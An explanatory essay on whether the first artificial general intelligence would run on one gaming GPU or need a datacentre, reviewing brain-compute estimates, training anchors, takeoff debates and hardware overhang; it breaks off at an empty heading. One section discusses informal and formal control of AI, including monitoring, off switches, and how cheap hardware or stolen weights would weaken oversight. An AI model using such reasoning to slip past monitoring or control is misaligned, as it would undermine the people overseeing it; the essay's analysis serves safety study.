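# Would the first artificial general intelligence need one GPU or a datacentre?

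## The question and the terms it is asked in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the intellectual work of a capable human across domains, including learning what it does not yet know. Researchers disagree widely about how much computing hardware the first such system will need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gave 75% odds that a single gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. Many others expect AGI to come from the kind of datacentre where companies now train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest of these at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and had 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for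 its computing equipment. In September, Musk said 550,000 graphics chips were already running there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

For comparison, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the city of San Diego's average power use as about 800 MW. The list's 6 November version ranks Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch works largely from satellite pictures and permits, and about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. A site also need not be devoted to one AI, and three companies share Colossus 2. Its size is best read as roughly the most power that one owner could put behind a single system at one place today, not as an estimate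 of what AGI requires.

### What the hardware figures measure

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia sells them one at a time for gaming PCs and by the hundred thousand for datacentres. Byrnes mentions sales of about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly to individuals.

Counting chips is a crude way to compare sites because chips differ so much in performance. An "H100-equivalent" is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a datacentre GPU. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the nearly 500,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle in October 2025 amounted to about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 in April 2026 at 556,000 H100-equivalents. On average, each chip at Colossus 2 therefore had about four times the peak performance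 of one at New Carlisle. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine does each second. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 83 trillion operations a second. By Epoch's conversion, the Colossus 2 datacentre at its present size does about 2.9 × 10^21 operations a second, 35 million times as many. That ratio somewhat overstates the datacentre's advantage, because Epoch counts operations on short 8-bit numbers, which are easier to compute than the operations in the RTX 4090's figure. Jacob Cannell, a writer on brain-inspired AI whom Byrnes quotes, puts the GPUs of 2022 at up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Using his figure, the ratio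 falls to about three million, which is more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a trained system. Running compute, or inference compute, is the FLOP/s needed to operate one copy of it afterwards. How the two relate is disputed. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, has put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million", which Byrnes thinks he extrapolated from current language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

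Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Suppose one copy of an AGI needs 10^14 FLOP/s, which is the figure Byrnes regards as a very conservative upper bound. A year of running then comes to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and twenty years of learning to about 6 × 10^22. One RTX 4090 at full speed would take 24 years over that, and Colossus 2, on paper, 22 seconds. Now put in a factor of 300 million in place of 20. The total rises to about 10^30 FLOP, and Colossus 2 itself would need ten years. (No real machine keeps up its peak rate, and not every computation splits neatly across half a million chips, so the true times would be longer.)

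The claim that one GPU is enough to train an AGI is therefore incomplete unless it says how long training would take. In his later essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough both to train an AGI from scratch and to run it. For training to take less than a couple of decades, the system would have to either learn from much less experience than a human gets or need well below 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Byrnes does think the real requirement is lower than 10^14 FLOP/s, but this assumption goes beyond the 75% estimate.

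A chip can run short of memory and memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Memory is the amount of data the chip can hold ready for use, measured in bytes. Nvidia sold the RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes (GB), though Byrnes's calculation uses 16 GB. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch that data, which for this card is 10^12 bytes, or 1,000 GB, a second. In the time the card takes to fetch one byte, it could do about 80 operations. An AI that fetches a lot of stored knowledge and does little arithmetic on each piece will therefore leave most of the chip idle, and its speed will depend on bandwidth rather than FLOP/s.

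### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Authors define AGI differently, and a more demanding definition may call for different hardware. In 2023 Byrnes meant an AI that could invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann could, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. Both standards are much more demanding than holding a conversation or passing an exam.

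Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Byrnes's definition is similar but includes speed, describing an AI that figures things out "much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains". He expects a new kind of AI to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from the first results that look at all impressive to superintelligence. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years of work in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which language models improve step by step and eventually do the research themselves.

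Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People describe it by its speed and the number of actors involved. The argument over both goes back to a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought one project could produce an AI that improved itself so quickly that it left everybody else behind. Hanson expected progress to spread over many firms that buy, copy and build on each other's work, with no single firm pulling far ahead.

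Hardware was part of this debate from the start, because a small project can only get far ahead of the rest of the world if its own computers are enough. Yudkowsky's side became associated with the phrase "brain in a box in a basement", which Byrnes uses as the subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1*. In the scenario he gives that name, a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes reports that most people in AI safety now consider the idea extremely unlikely or already refuted. He still believes most of it, though in his version the AI doesn't need to rewrite itself to reach superintelligence.

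### Four requirements under one name

"How much hardware does AGI need?" can mean the hardware needed to discover the algorithm, to train a system with it, to run one copy at human speed, or to run a superhuman system. A person may give a different answer for each meaning without contradicting themselves.

Who could discover AGI depends on how it is reached. Byrnes thinks the way there is through researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, and he points out that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. A startup or a university group could then make the decisive discovery, and might bring it to human level on the machines it already had. But if AGI comes from making a language model bigger, the discovery happens in the large training run itself, not in a small experiment beforehand, so only the owner of a datacentre can make it.

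Training hardware determines who can build a system from scratch, but has less effect on who ends up with one. Byrnes expects the trained weights (the numbers that store what a system has learned) to reach the dark web eventually, even if only a few closely watched companies could afford the training. Other people could then adapt the stolen system with much less computing power than it took to make. So if an AGI needed a datacentre for training but only one GPU to run, others could run it on a home computer once it had been built.

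The hardware needed to run one copy of an AGI depends on how fast it must run, and a slower copy needs less. Alongside his 75%, Byrnes gives 85% odds that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will run a human-level AGI at a fifth of human speed or better. An AI running at a fifth of human speed would take a working week to do a day's work, which is too slow for conversation but might be fast enough for designing a chip or planning a crime.

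Extra hardware could provide superhuman ability by running more copies of an AGI, faster copies, or one larger system. If one copy needs little hardware, the chips for this already exist. A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that could run many copies of a new AI as soon as its algorithm is known. Byrnes believes there will be enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that an earlier AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely because less of an overhang would have built up. Byrnes answers that if one gaming card is enough to run an AGI, a large overhang built up long ago. There would be hardly any overhang if one copy needed a large part of the Colossus 2 datacentre.

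### The first working system and the optimised one

Byrnes also specifies in a footnote that his 75% estimate is for the hardware an AGI needs three years after people widely know how to build one. Secrecy would lengthen that period, and help from the AGIs themselves would shorten it. The estimate therefore does not cover the first working system. He says only that it is "very much open to question" whether that system will run on one of the world's biggest clusters.

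Other estimates apply to different dates. By early 2023, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had estimated the computing power of a human-parity AGI five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about as much as 3,600 RTX 4090s and some 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. The difference in dates cannot explain the gap, because the forecasters allowed two more years for improvement than Byrnes did, which should have lowered their figure. A difference in the ability required might explain it. Byrnes reads the Metaculus test as far easier than science at von Neumann's level, and suspects that a huge language model could pass it by brute force. If so, the forecasters may have pictured a much less efficient kind of machine.

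Yudkowsky's hardware estimates are at the extreme low end. He has said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that the most humans might achieve unaided, after a hundred years of work or perhaps a thousand, is AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the 286 estimate, partly because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Both estimates concern what is eventually possible, so an author could accept them and still expect the first AGI to fill a datacentre.

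In the conversation where Yudkowsky made these remarks, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, meaning that reaching a fixed level of performance took 44 times less compute. At that pace, efficiency improves about fivefold in three years, so an AGI that began on 10,000 GPUs would still need about 2,000 by Byrnes's date. The difference in dates can explain some of the disagreement, but getting from a datacentre to one gaming card in three years would require much faster progress. Anyone who expects AGI to run on one card presumably expects a different kind of algorithm from the outset, as Byrnes does.

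One objection is that only the first system matters, because by the time AGI is cheap, people will either be dead or have trustworthy AGIs to advise them. Byrnes does not accept that the prospect of such advisers is a reason to put off thinking about what comes after. The objection is still a reason to state which date a hardware estimate refers to, because someone worried about who builds the first AGI needs a different number from someone worried about who owns one three years later.

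### Informal and formal control

Informal control means keeping an AI safe by rules, monitoring, testing and human supervision, without a proof that it is safe. Examples include a licence for large training runs, a team of outside testers and an operator with an off switch. Formal control means keeping an AI safe by a mathematical proof that it, or the machinery around it, meets a stated specification. For example, a proof might show that a program can never send data out of its own machine, but it would not guarantee anything about what the program does inside that machine. This is a working distinction that the field has not agreed on, and a safety plan could easily use both kinds of control.

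The amount of hardware an AGI needs affects informal control because inspectors have to find a machine before they can inspect it. Byrnes considers regulation and monitoring more plausible for an algorithm that needs thousands of high-end GPUs than for one that runs on a gaming PC, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he expects the number of actors able to train a superintelligence to reach the tens of thousands once the method is public. The amount of hardware also affects formal control, since a proof about the machinery around one computer has less to cover than a proof about a site with half a million chips. But a proof about one copy does not constrain unproven copies, so if AGI runs on hardware that people already have at home, somebody must still persuade or compel all of them to use the proven version.

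## Estimating the requirement from the human brain

Nobody has built an AGI, so nobody can measure how much computation one needs. The human brain is the only working example of a general intelligence, and both those who expect AGI to run on a gaming card and those who expect it to fill a datacentre base their estimates on it. The brain uses a finite amount of computation, so a machine that used the brain's methods efficiently would need no more.

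*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares estimating the requirement from the brain to planning a bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, though a better design might take fewer. If the old bridge is steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks can do the job of a steel beam. The brain is more like the steel bridge, because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. Such an estimate gives an amount of computation that would be enough with the right software. It does not show how hard that software is to write, or whether the first people to succeed will write it well.

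People also disagree about how efficient a machine would be compared with the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes one camp that expects AGI to beat the brain easily, because evolution hardly selected humans for writing code or inventing technology. Another camp expects AGI to lag behind for a long time, because evolution gave the brain finely tuned machinery that programmers would have to rediscover. Byrnes mostly rejects a long lag, but he also doubts that cleverer design will let machines beat the brain by much. He guesses that the brain wastes perhaps half its computation on things an AGI could do without, such as the sense of smell. He is more uncertain about how well silicon suits the brain's algorithm.

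### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He most trusts what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

A brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which sets how hard an arriving spike pushes the next neuron towards firing or away from it. Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell matters for thinking only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. This lets him leave out most of the chemistry. What remains is a multiplication:

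FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses lie between 10^14 and 10^15. Several earlier authors used 100 spikes a second for the firing rate, which Carlsmith thinks is far too high because spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and his own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

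The number of FLOP needed per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP. That covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's 40-FLOP model of how a synapse's response rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for complications that nobody has modelled. Multiplying the number of synapses by spikes per second and FLOP per spike gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s at the low end and 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s at the high end.

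The estimate must cover both synapses and the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. A very simple model of firing takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the cell's electrical behaviour, takes about a million. For 10^11 neurons this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s again. Learning fits into much the same range. Several experts told Carlsmith to expect something like gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks, which takes about twice as much compute as running a network that does not learn. He guesses that the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like messengers that drift between cells, add little to the total because most of them are slow or imprecise.

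The three estimates do not confirm one another just because their ranges match. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike and then saw how much an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. The range is also too wide to settle whether one card would be enough, since it runs from an eighth of an RTX 4090's peak speed to the combined peak speed of about 1,200 of them. Even the top end is about one part in 29,000 of the peak speed of Colossus 2.

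The requirement could be above this range. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network in 2020 to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running it takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed as much, the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s. Neuroscientists have also struggled to simulate far smaller nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. This failure is evidence of missing knowledge more than missing hardware, because at 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron the whole worm would take 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one gaming card can do.

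Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Recordings from living brains show that thousands of neighbouring neurons often vary together in only about ten independent ways, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain needs many of them to represent one value reliably. A computer stores values reliably, so it could store each one once. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than the reasons for a higher one, and says he would first investigate summarising groups of neurons in this way.

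### Other methods, and how sure Carlsmith is

Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up from the computation that job requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that detecting an edge or a movement takes 100 calculations. The retina has a million output fibres and handles about ten images a second, so matching it would take 10^9 calculations a second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

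The retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to the level of light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the retina's output. By Carlsmith's rough scaling, these networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, which would put the brain at 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He gives this estimate little weight because nobody has tried to find the smallest network that can make the predictions. He also compared the visual cortex with programs that sort photographs into categories, and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That estimate depends on how much of the visual cortex such a program replaces, which is hard to decide.

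Landauer's principle gives an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. It states that erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can stand in for each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match it. This is more than twice the peak speed of Colossus 2, so the limit rules out very little. The true requirement is probably far lower, because the brain's parts use far more energy than the physical minimum. A single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the energy needed to erase a bit. The research group AI Impacts instead compared how fast brains and computers move information around, and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this figure but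 did not check it.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, which is the combined peak speed of about 12 RTX 4090s. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both judgements assume adequate memory and bandwidth, which a real machine may lack.

Much higher figures come from work on brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would need, and their answer depends almost entirely on how detailed the copy has to be.

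| Estimate | What it models | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up to the brain | 10^14 | 1 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.1 to 1,200 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 12 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 12,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | The chemistry of each cell | 10^25 | 120 billion |
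| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Single molecules | 10^43 | about 10^29 |

Moravec counted calculations, which are not quite the same as FLOP. At a workshop on brain emulation, an informal poll favoured a level of detail between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, which would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. These numbers are consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, which is for a machine that only has to do the same tasks as the brain. Emulation is meant to work without an understanding of how the brain works, so it has to include any detail that might matter.

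### How Byrnes gets to 10^14

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's multiplication and takes the low end of each factor. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15. As far as he can tell, the higher number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and from a calculation that gives every neuron as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1. He thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty, since in one model he finds plausible, the inputs to a pyramidal cell do little more than the logical operations AND and OR. The product is 10^13 FLOP/s.

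He then argues that even this is too much, because it is the compute needed to imitate neurons, which an AGI would not have to do. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, in a few clock cycles. Or it can simulate a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, transistor by transistor, which means keeping track of thousands of parts. Both give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more work.

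The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, is a real example. It ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the console. Yet looser imitations, which played recognisably the same games, had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Carlsmith makes the same point with the V100, an Nvidia datacentre chip with 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Somebody who did not know how the chip worked, and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick, would estimate that it performed 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

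Byrnes cuts the brain figure by a factor of perhaps 100 on these grounds, though he says he is not justifying the exact number. His preferred inputs then give about 10^11 FLOP/s. He settles on 10^14, which he calls a very conservative upper bound because it is a thousand times higher.

The argument works for people who already understand the algorithm. A programmer can ignore a calculator's transistors because she knows that the calculator multiplies, but nobody yet knows the equivalent fact about the cortex. Carlsmith warns that, without that knowledge, a count of parts could also come out too low, because a model at that level might fail to think at all. Similarly, Byrnes's main worry about his own estimate is that AI researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and will make up for it with scale. His 10^14 therefore depends on somebody finding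 an algorithm like the brain's, which in turn depends on whether intelligence has a fairly simple core.

### Cannell's objection: sparse brains and dense chips

Jacob Cannell accepts a figure of about 10^14 spikes through synapses a second, but in the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he disputes that a GPU rated at 10^14 FLOP/s could process them that fast.

A GPU reaches its advertised speed when it multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers. It is fast because it processes every entry in a fixed order without checking whether any can be skipped. Engineers call this a dense operation. The brain is sparse, meaning that most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them and most synapses are silent at any given moment. A missing connection requires no work from the brain, but in a dense matrix it becomes a zero, and the GPU takes as long to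 multiply by zero as by any other number.

Cannell estimates that at most a tenth of the possible connections in the cortex exist. A matrix that holds 10^14 synapses therefore needs 10^15 entries, most of them zeros. Processing the whole matrix 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound. That would require 100 RTX 4090s at the most generous figure for the card's speed, about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, or 1,200 at the speed Byrnes uses. Cannell also arrives at 100 cards through a separate calculation, based on how fast a card can read the synapses from its memory.

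Carlsmith's estimate assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives, which he calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". He regards the computation wasted on zeros as an engineering challenge that some newer chips try to solve, but he concedes that the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude without this assumption. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

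Byrnes replies that there is no reason for a program to copy the brain's wiring. The brain may represent an idea by activating a few scattered neurons out of an enormous pool, but a programmer could represent the same idea with a serial number. Neurons in the cortex form tightly connected groups of around 100, called minicolumns, and a program might treat each group as one unit.

Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He estimates that one pass forward and back through its network takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, and he treats this as roughly one thought, which takes a person perhaps 0.3 seconds. He assigns about a tenth of the cortex to the language and general knowledge that GPT-3 handles. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that tenth uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought, ten times as much as GPT-3. Cannell puts the GPT-3 figure nearer 8 ×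 10^11 FLOP and thinks the brain may run at only 10^13 FLOP/s, which would make the two about equal.

On either count, a dense network on ordinary GPUs produced fluent language without needing a thousand times more computation because it was dense. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the same tenth of the cortex would use thousands of times as much computation per thought as GPT-3. This is decent evidence against 10^17 FLOP/s as the requirement for language. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because GPT-3 reasoned much less well than a person does, and the abilities it lacked may be the ones that need the most computation. Cannell's explanation is that GPT-3 can be much smaller than the brain's language areas because it learned from hundreds of times as much text, which shifts some of the computation from running the model to training it.

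### From running to training: the biological anchors

Training an AI system usually takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. His report estimates only the computation needed for running. He wrote it partly to supply a number for his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

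In a draft report she circulated in 2020, Cotra took several quantities from biology and treated each as a guess at the total training compute. She calls these guesses biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in that time. One RTX 4090 at full speed would need 380 years to do the same amount of computation, and Colossus 2 would need about six minutes. The anchor is too low for language models. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of the lifetime estimate, and was nowhere near an adult's ability. Companies have since gone well past 10^24 FLOP without matching everything a person can do. The anchor could still be right for a method that learns more like a child.

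The neural-network anchors assume that AGI will come from a network about as powerful as the brain, trained in the way companies train networks now. Larger networks need more examples, and experiments with smaller ones show roughly how many more. The total computation also depends on the horizon, Cotra's term for how long the system has to act before it finds out how well it did. A system guessing the next word gets feedback at once, while one running a company may get none for months. Suppose, for illustration, that a network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10^29 FLOP, or about 13 months on Colossus 2. With a horizon of one hour, it takes nearly 4,000 years on the same machine. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons and put most of her weight on the neural-network anchors.

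The evolution anchor assumes that researchers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Its estimate is the total computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived since neurons first appeared, most of them tiny, which comes to about 10^41 FLOP. Colossus 2 would need about a trillion years to do that much computation. Hardly anyone expects training to require this much, since researchers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce intelligence, so the anchor is useful mainly as an upper limit.

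The lifetime and evolution anchors for training compute are 17 orders of magnitude apart, while Carlsmith's range for the compute needed to match the brain spans four. Evidence from the brain therefore narrows the estimate of the hardware needed to run an AGI far more than the estimate for training one. The training figures offer more support for the view that an AGI would need a datacentre.

### Why the training ratio is 20 for a person and millions for a machine

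The ratio of training compute to a year's running compute is about 20 for Byrnes's young engineer and "several hundred million" in the estimate he quotes from Karnofsky. A brain learns while it runs, with no extra computation, so the human ratio is just the engineer's age in years. For a machine that also uses the same computation per moment for learning as for work, the ratio is likewise the number of years of experience it goes through in training.

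Dividing GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 training FLOP by 8 × 10^11 per pass gives nearly 4 × 10^11 passes, or about 3,600 years of experience if each pass counts as a 0.3-second thought. So the ratio was already in the thousands for a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that act as synaptic weights. A network with one parameter for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would have about 570 times as many. If the training data grew in proportion, as a widely used rule called Chinchilla scaling recommends, the experience would come to about two million years. If each pass counted as 45 seconds instead of 0.3, the ratio would reach 300 million.

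The researcher Carl Shulman has offered one explanation of why a person manages on twenty years of learning. He argues that a brain of this size would keep benefiting from millions of years of learning, but that early humans died of other causes long before then. On this view, the human brain is a very large network whose training ends early. Cannell similarly argues that an animal can grow extra synapses more easily than it can spend more time learning, so the brain uses a bigger network to learn from less experience.

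Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He doesn't believe the brain has anything like the memory capacity it would require. People also tend to plateau in a skill after some years of practice, which is odd if they are only at the start of a learning curve lasting millions of years. And the rule about data comes from transformers, the type of network behind language models, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for the cortex. If he is right, the large ratio is specific to one family of algorithms, and a different family could have a ratio close to the human one. The question remains open because nobody has built a machine that learns as widely as a person does from as little experience.

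### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in December 2021, in an essay whose title calls biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that you can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. The brain consumes about 20 watts, he points out, and nobody would conclude that AGI must arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also cites Moravec, who used his brain estimate in 1988 to predict machines of human ability by about 2010. Computers reached that estimate without matching human ability. In Yudkowsky's view, AGI will follow from new ideas about algorithms, which will change the requirement by an amount that can't be predicted from biological figures.

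Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors as loose bounds. If today's methods keep improving with scale, some amount of compute below the evolution anchor should be enough, which is worth knowing even if a better idea means AGI needs far less. Cotra had also allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every few years. That assumption covers steady progress, but not the kind Yudkowsky has in mind, where a new method replaces the old one altogether.

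The objection weakens predictions of when AGI will arrive more than estimates of how much hardware it needs. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, thousands of times Moravec's figure, and nobody knew how to make it think. Hardware is therefore not enough without the right program, as Carlsmith also says, but 10^14 or 10^15 FLOP/s might still be enough for somebody who had the program. Yudkowsky is right, though, that such estimates apply only to methods about as good as the brain's. An AGI developed from language models might need far more hardware than a brain-like one, and Carlsmith's range would not be evidence against that.

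## The case for one GPU

Byrnes expects AGI to run on a gaming card because he expects it to use an algorithm like the brain's. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a compact way of learning that every human brain uses and that nobody has yet written as a program. He thinks language models lack this core and that companies compensate with computing power and laborious engineering, which Cotra calls "scale" and "schlep". If so, the size of today's datacentres is a poor guide to how much hardware AGI would need.

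### From the cortex to a compact algorithm

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million copies of roughly the same unit, each with about six layers of neurons. He believes the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience.

A similar argument applies to the whole brain, even if the cortex is not so uniform. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes. That is far too little to set the strengths of 10^14 synapses one by one, so the genes must mostly supply a way of learning, which sets the strengths from experience.

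This way of learning is also very general. Byrnes points out that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and that life on the African savannah had no obvious connection with science. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change in the design of their brains. A person given an unfamiliar remote-operated robot learns to control it within hours. Byrnes thinks an AGI will learn each new job as a human trainee does, whereas many people who expect AGI to come from language models think that future AIs will do the research needed to adapt AI to each job.

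All this is good evidence that a general learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that it is simple. The genome's 750 megabytes would fill nearly 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the relevant figure is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuning, but guesses that a small team of programmers could reproduce it by trial and error.

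A short program may still need a lot of computation. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible line of play would fit on a page or two, but no computer could ever finish running it. Byrnes's argument that intelligence has a simple core therefore supports one GPU only if his estimate of the brain's computation, at most 10^14 FLOP/s, is also about right.

### What language models might be missing

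In June 2025 Byrnes predicted that language models would never be able to found and run a large company by themselves, whatever engineers added to them. *Foom & Doom 1* presents this as his belief and doesn't argue for it, but he expects events to settle it "quite soon". If language models do reach AGI before anybody finds the compact algorithm, the first AGI will need a datacentre even if Byrnes is right about the brain.

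Byrnes gives a reason to think that people and language models learn differently. A language model gets nearly all its power from imitating human text. Children also learn from other people, but they can develop language without anyone to imitate, as when children who had never encountered a grammatical language invented Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes says that a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it.

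Cannell disagrees about how large the difference is. In the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he cites brain-scanning studies that found similar activity in language models and the brain's language areas. He concludes that the two compute mostly the same things. In his view, enlarging GPT-3 is like enlarging only a person's language areas, and neither would produce a general intelligence.

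Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. Suppose the brain's visual areas were a convolutional network, which applies one set of feature detectors across the whole image, but scientists had only invented a cruder network that learns each part of the image separately. They would find similar features at similar depths in both and wrongly conclude that the two were the same. The main sign of a difference would be that the cruder network needed far more examples to learn. Byrnes is right that two trained networks can look alike even if they learned by different methods, but the thought experiment doesn't show that the brain's method is different, or that it would need a thousand times less computation.

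### What the 75% covers

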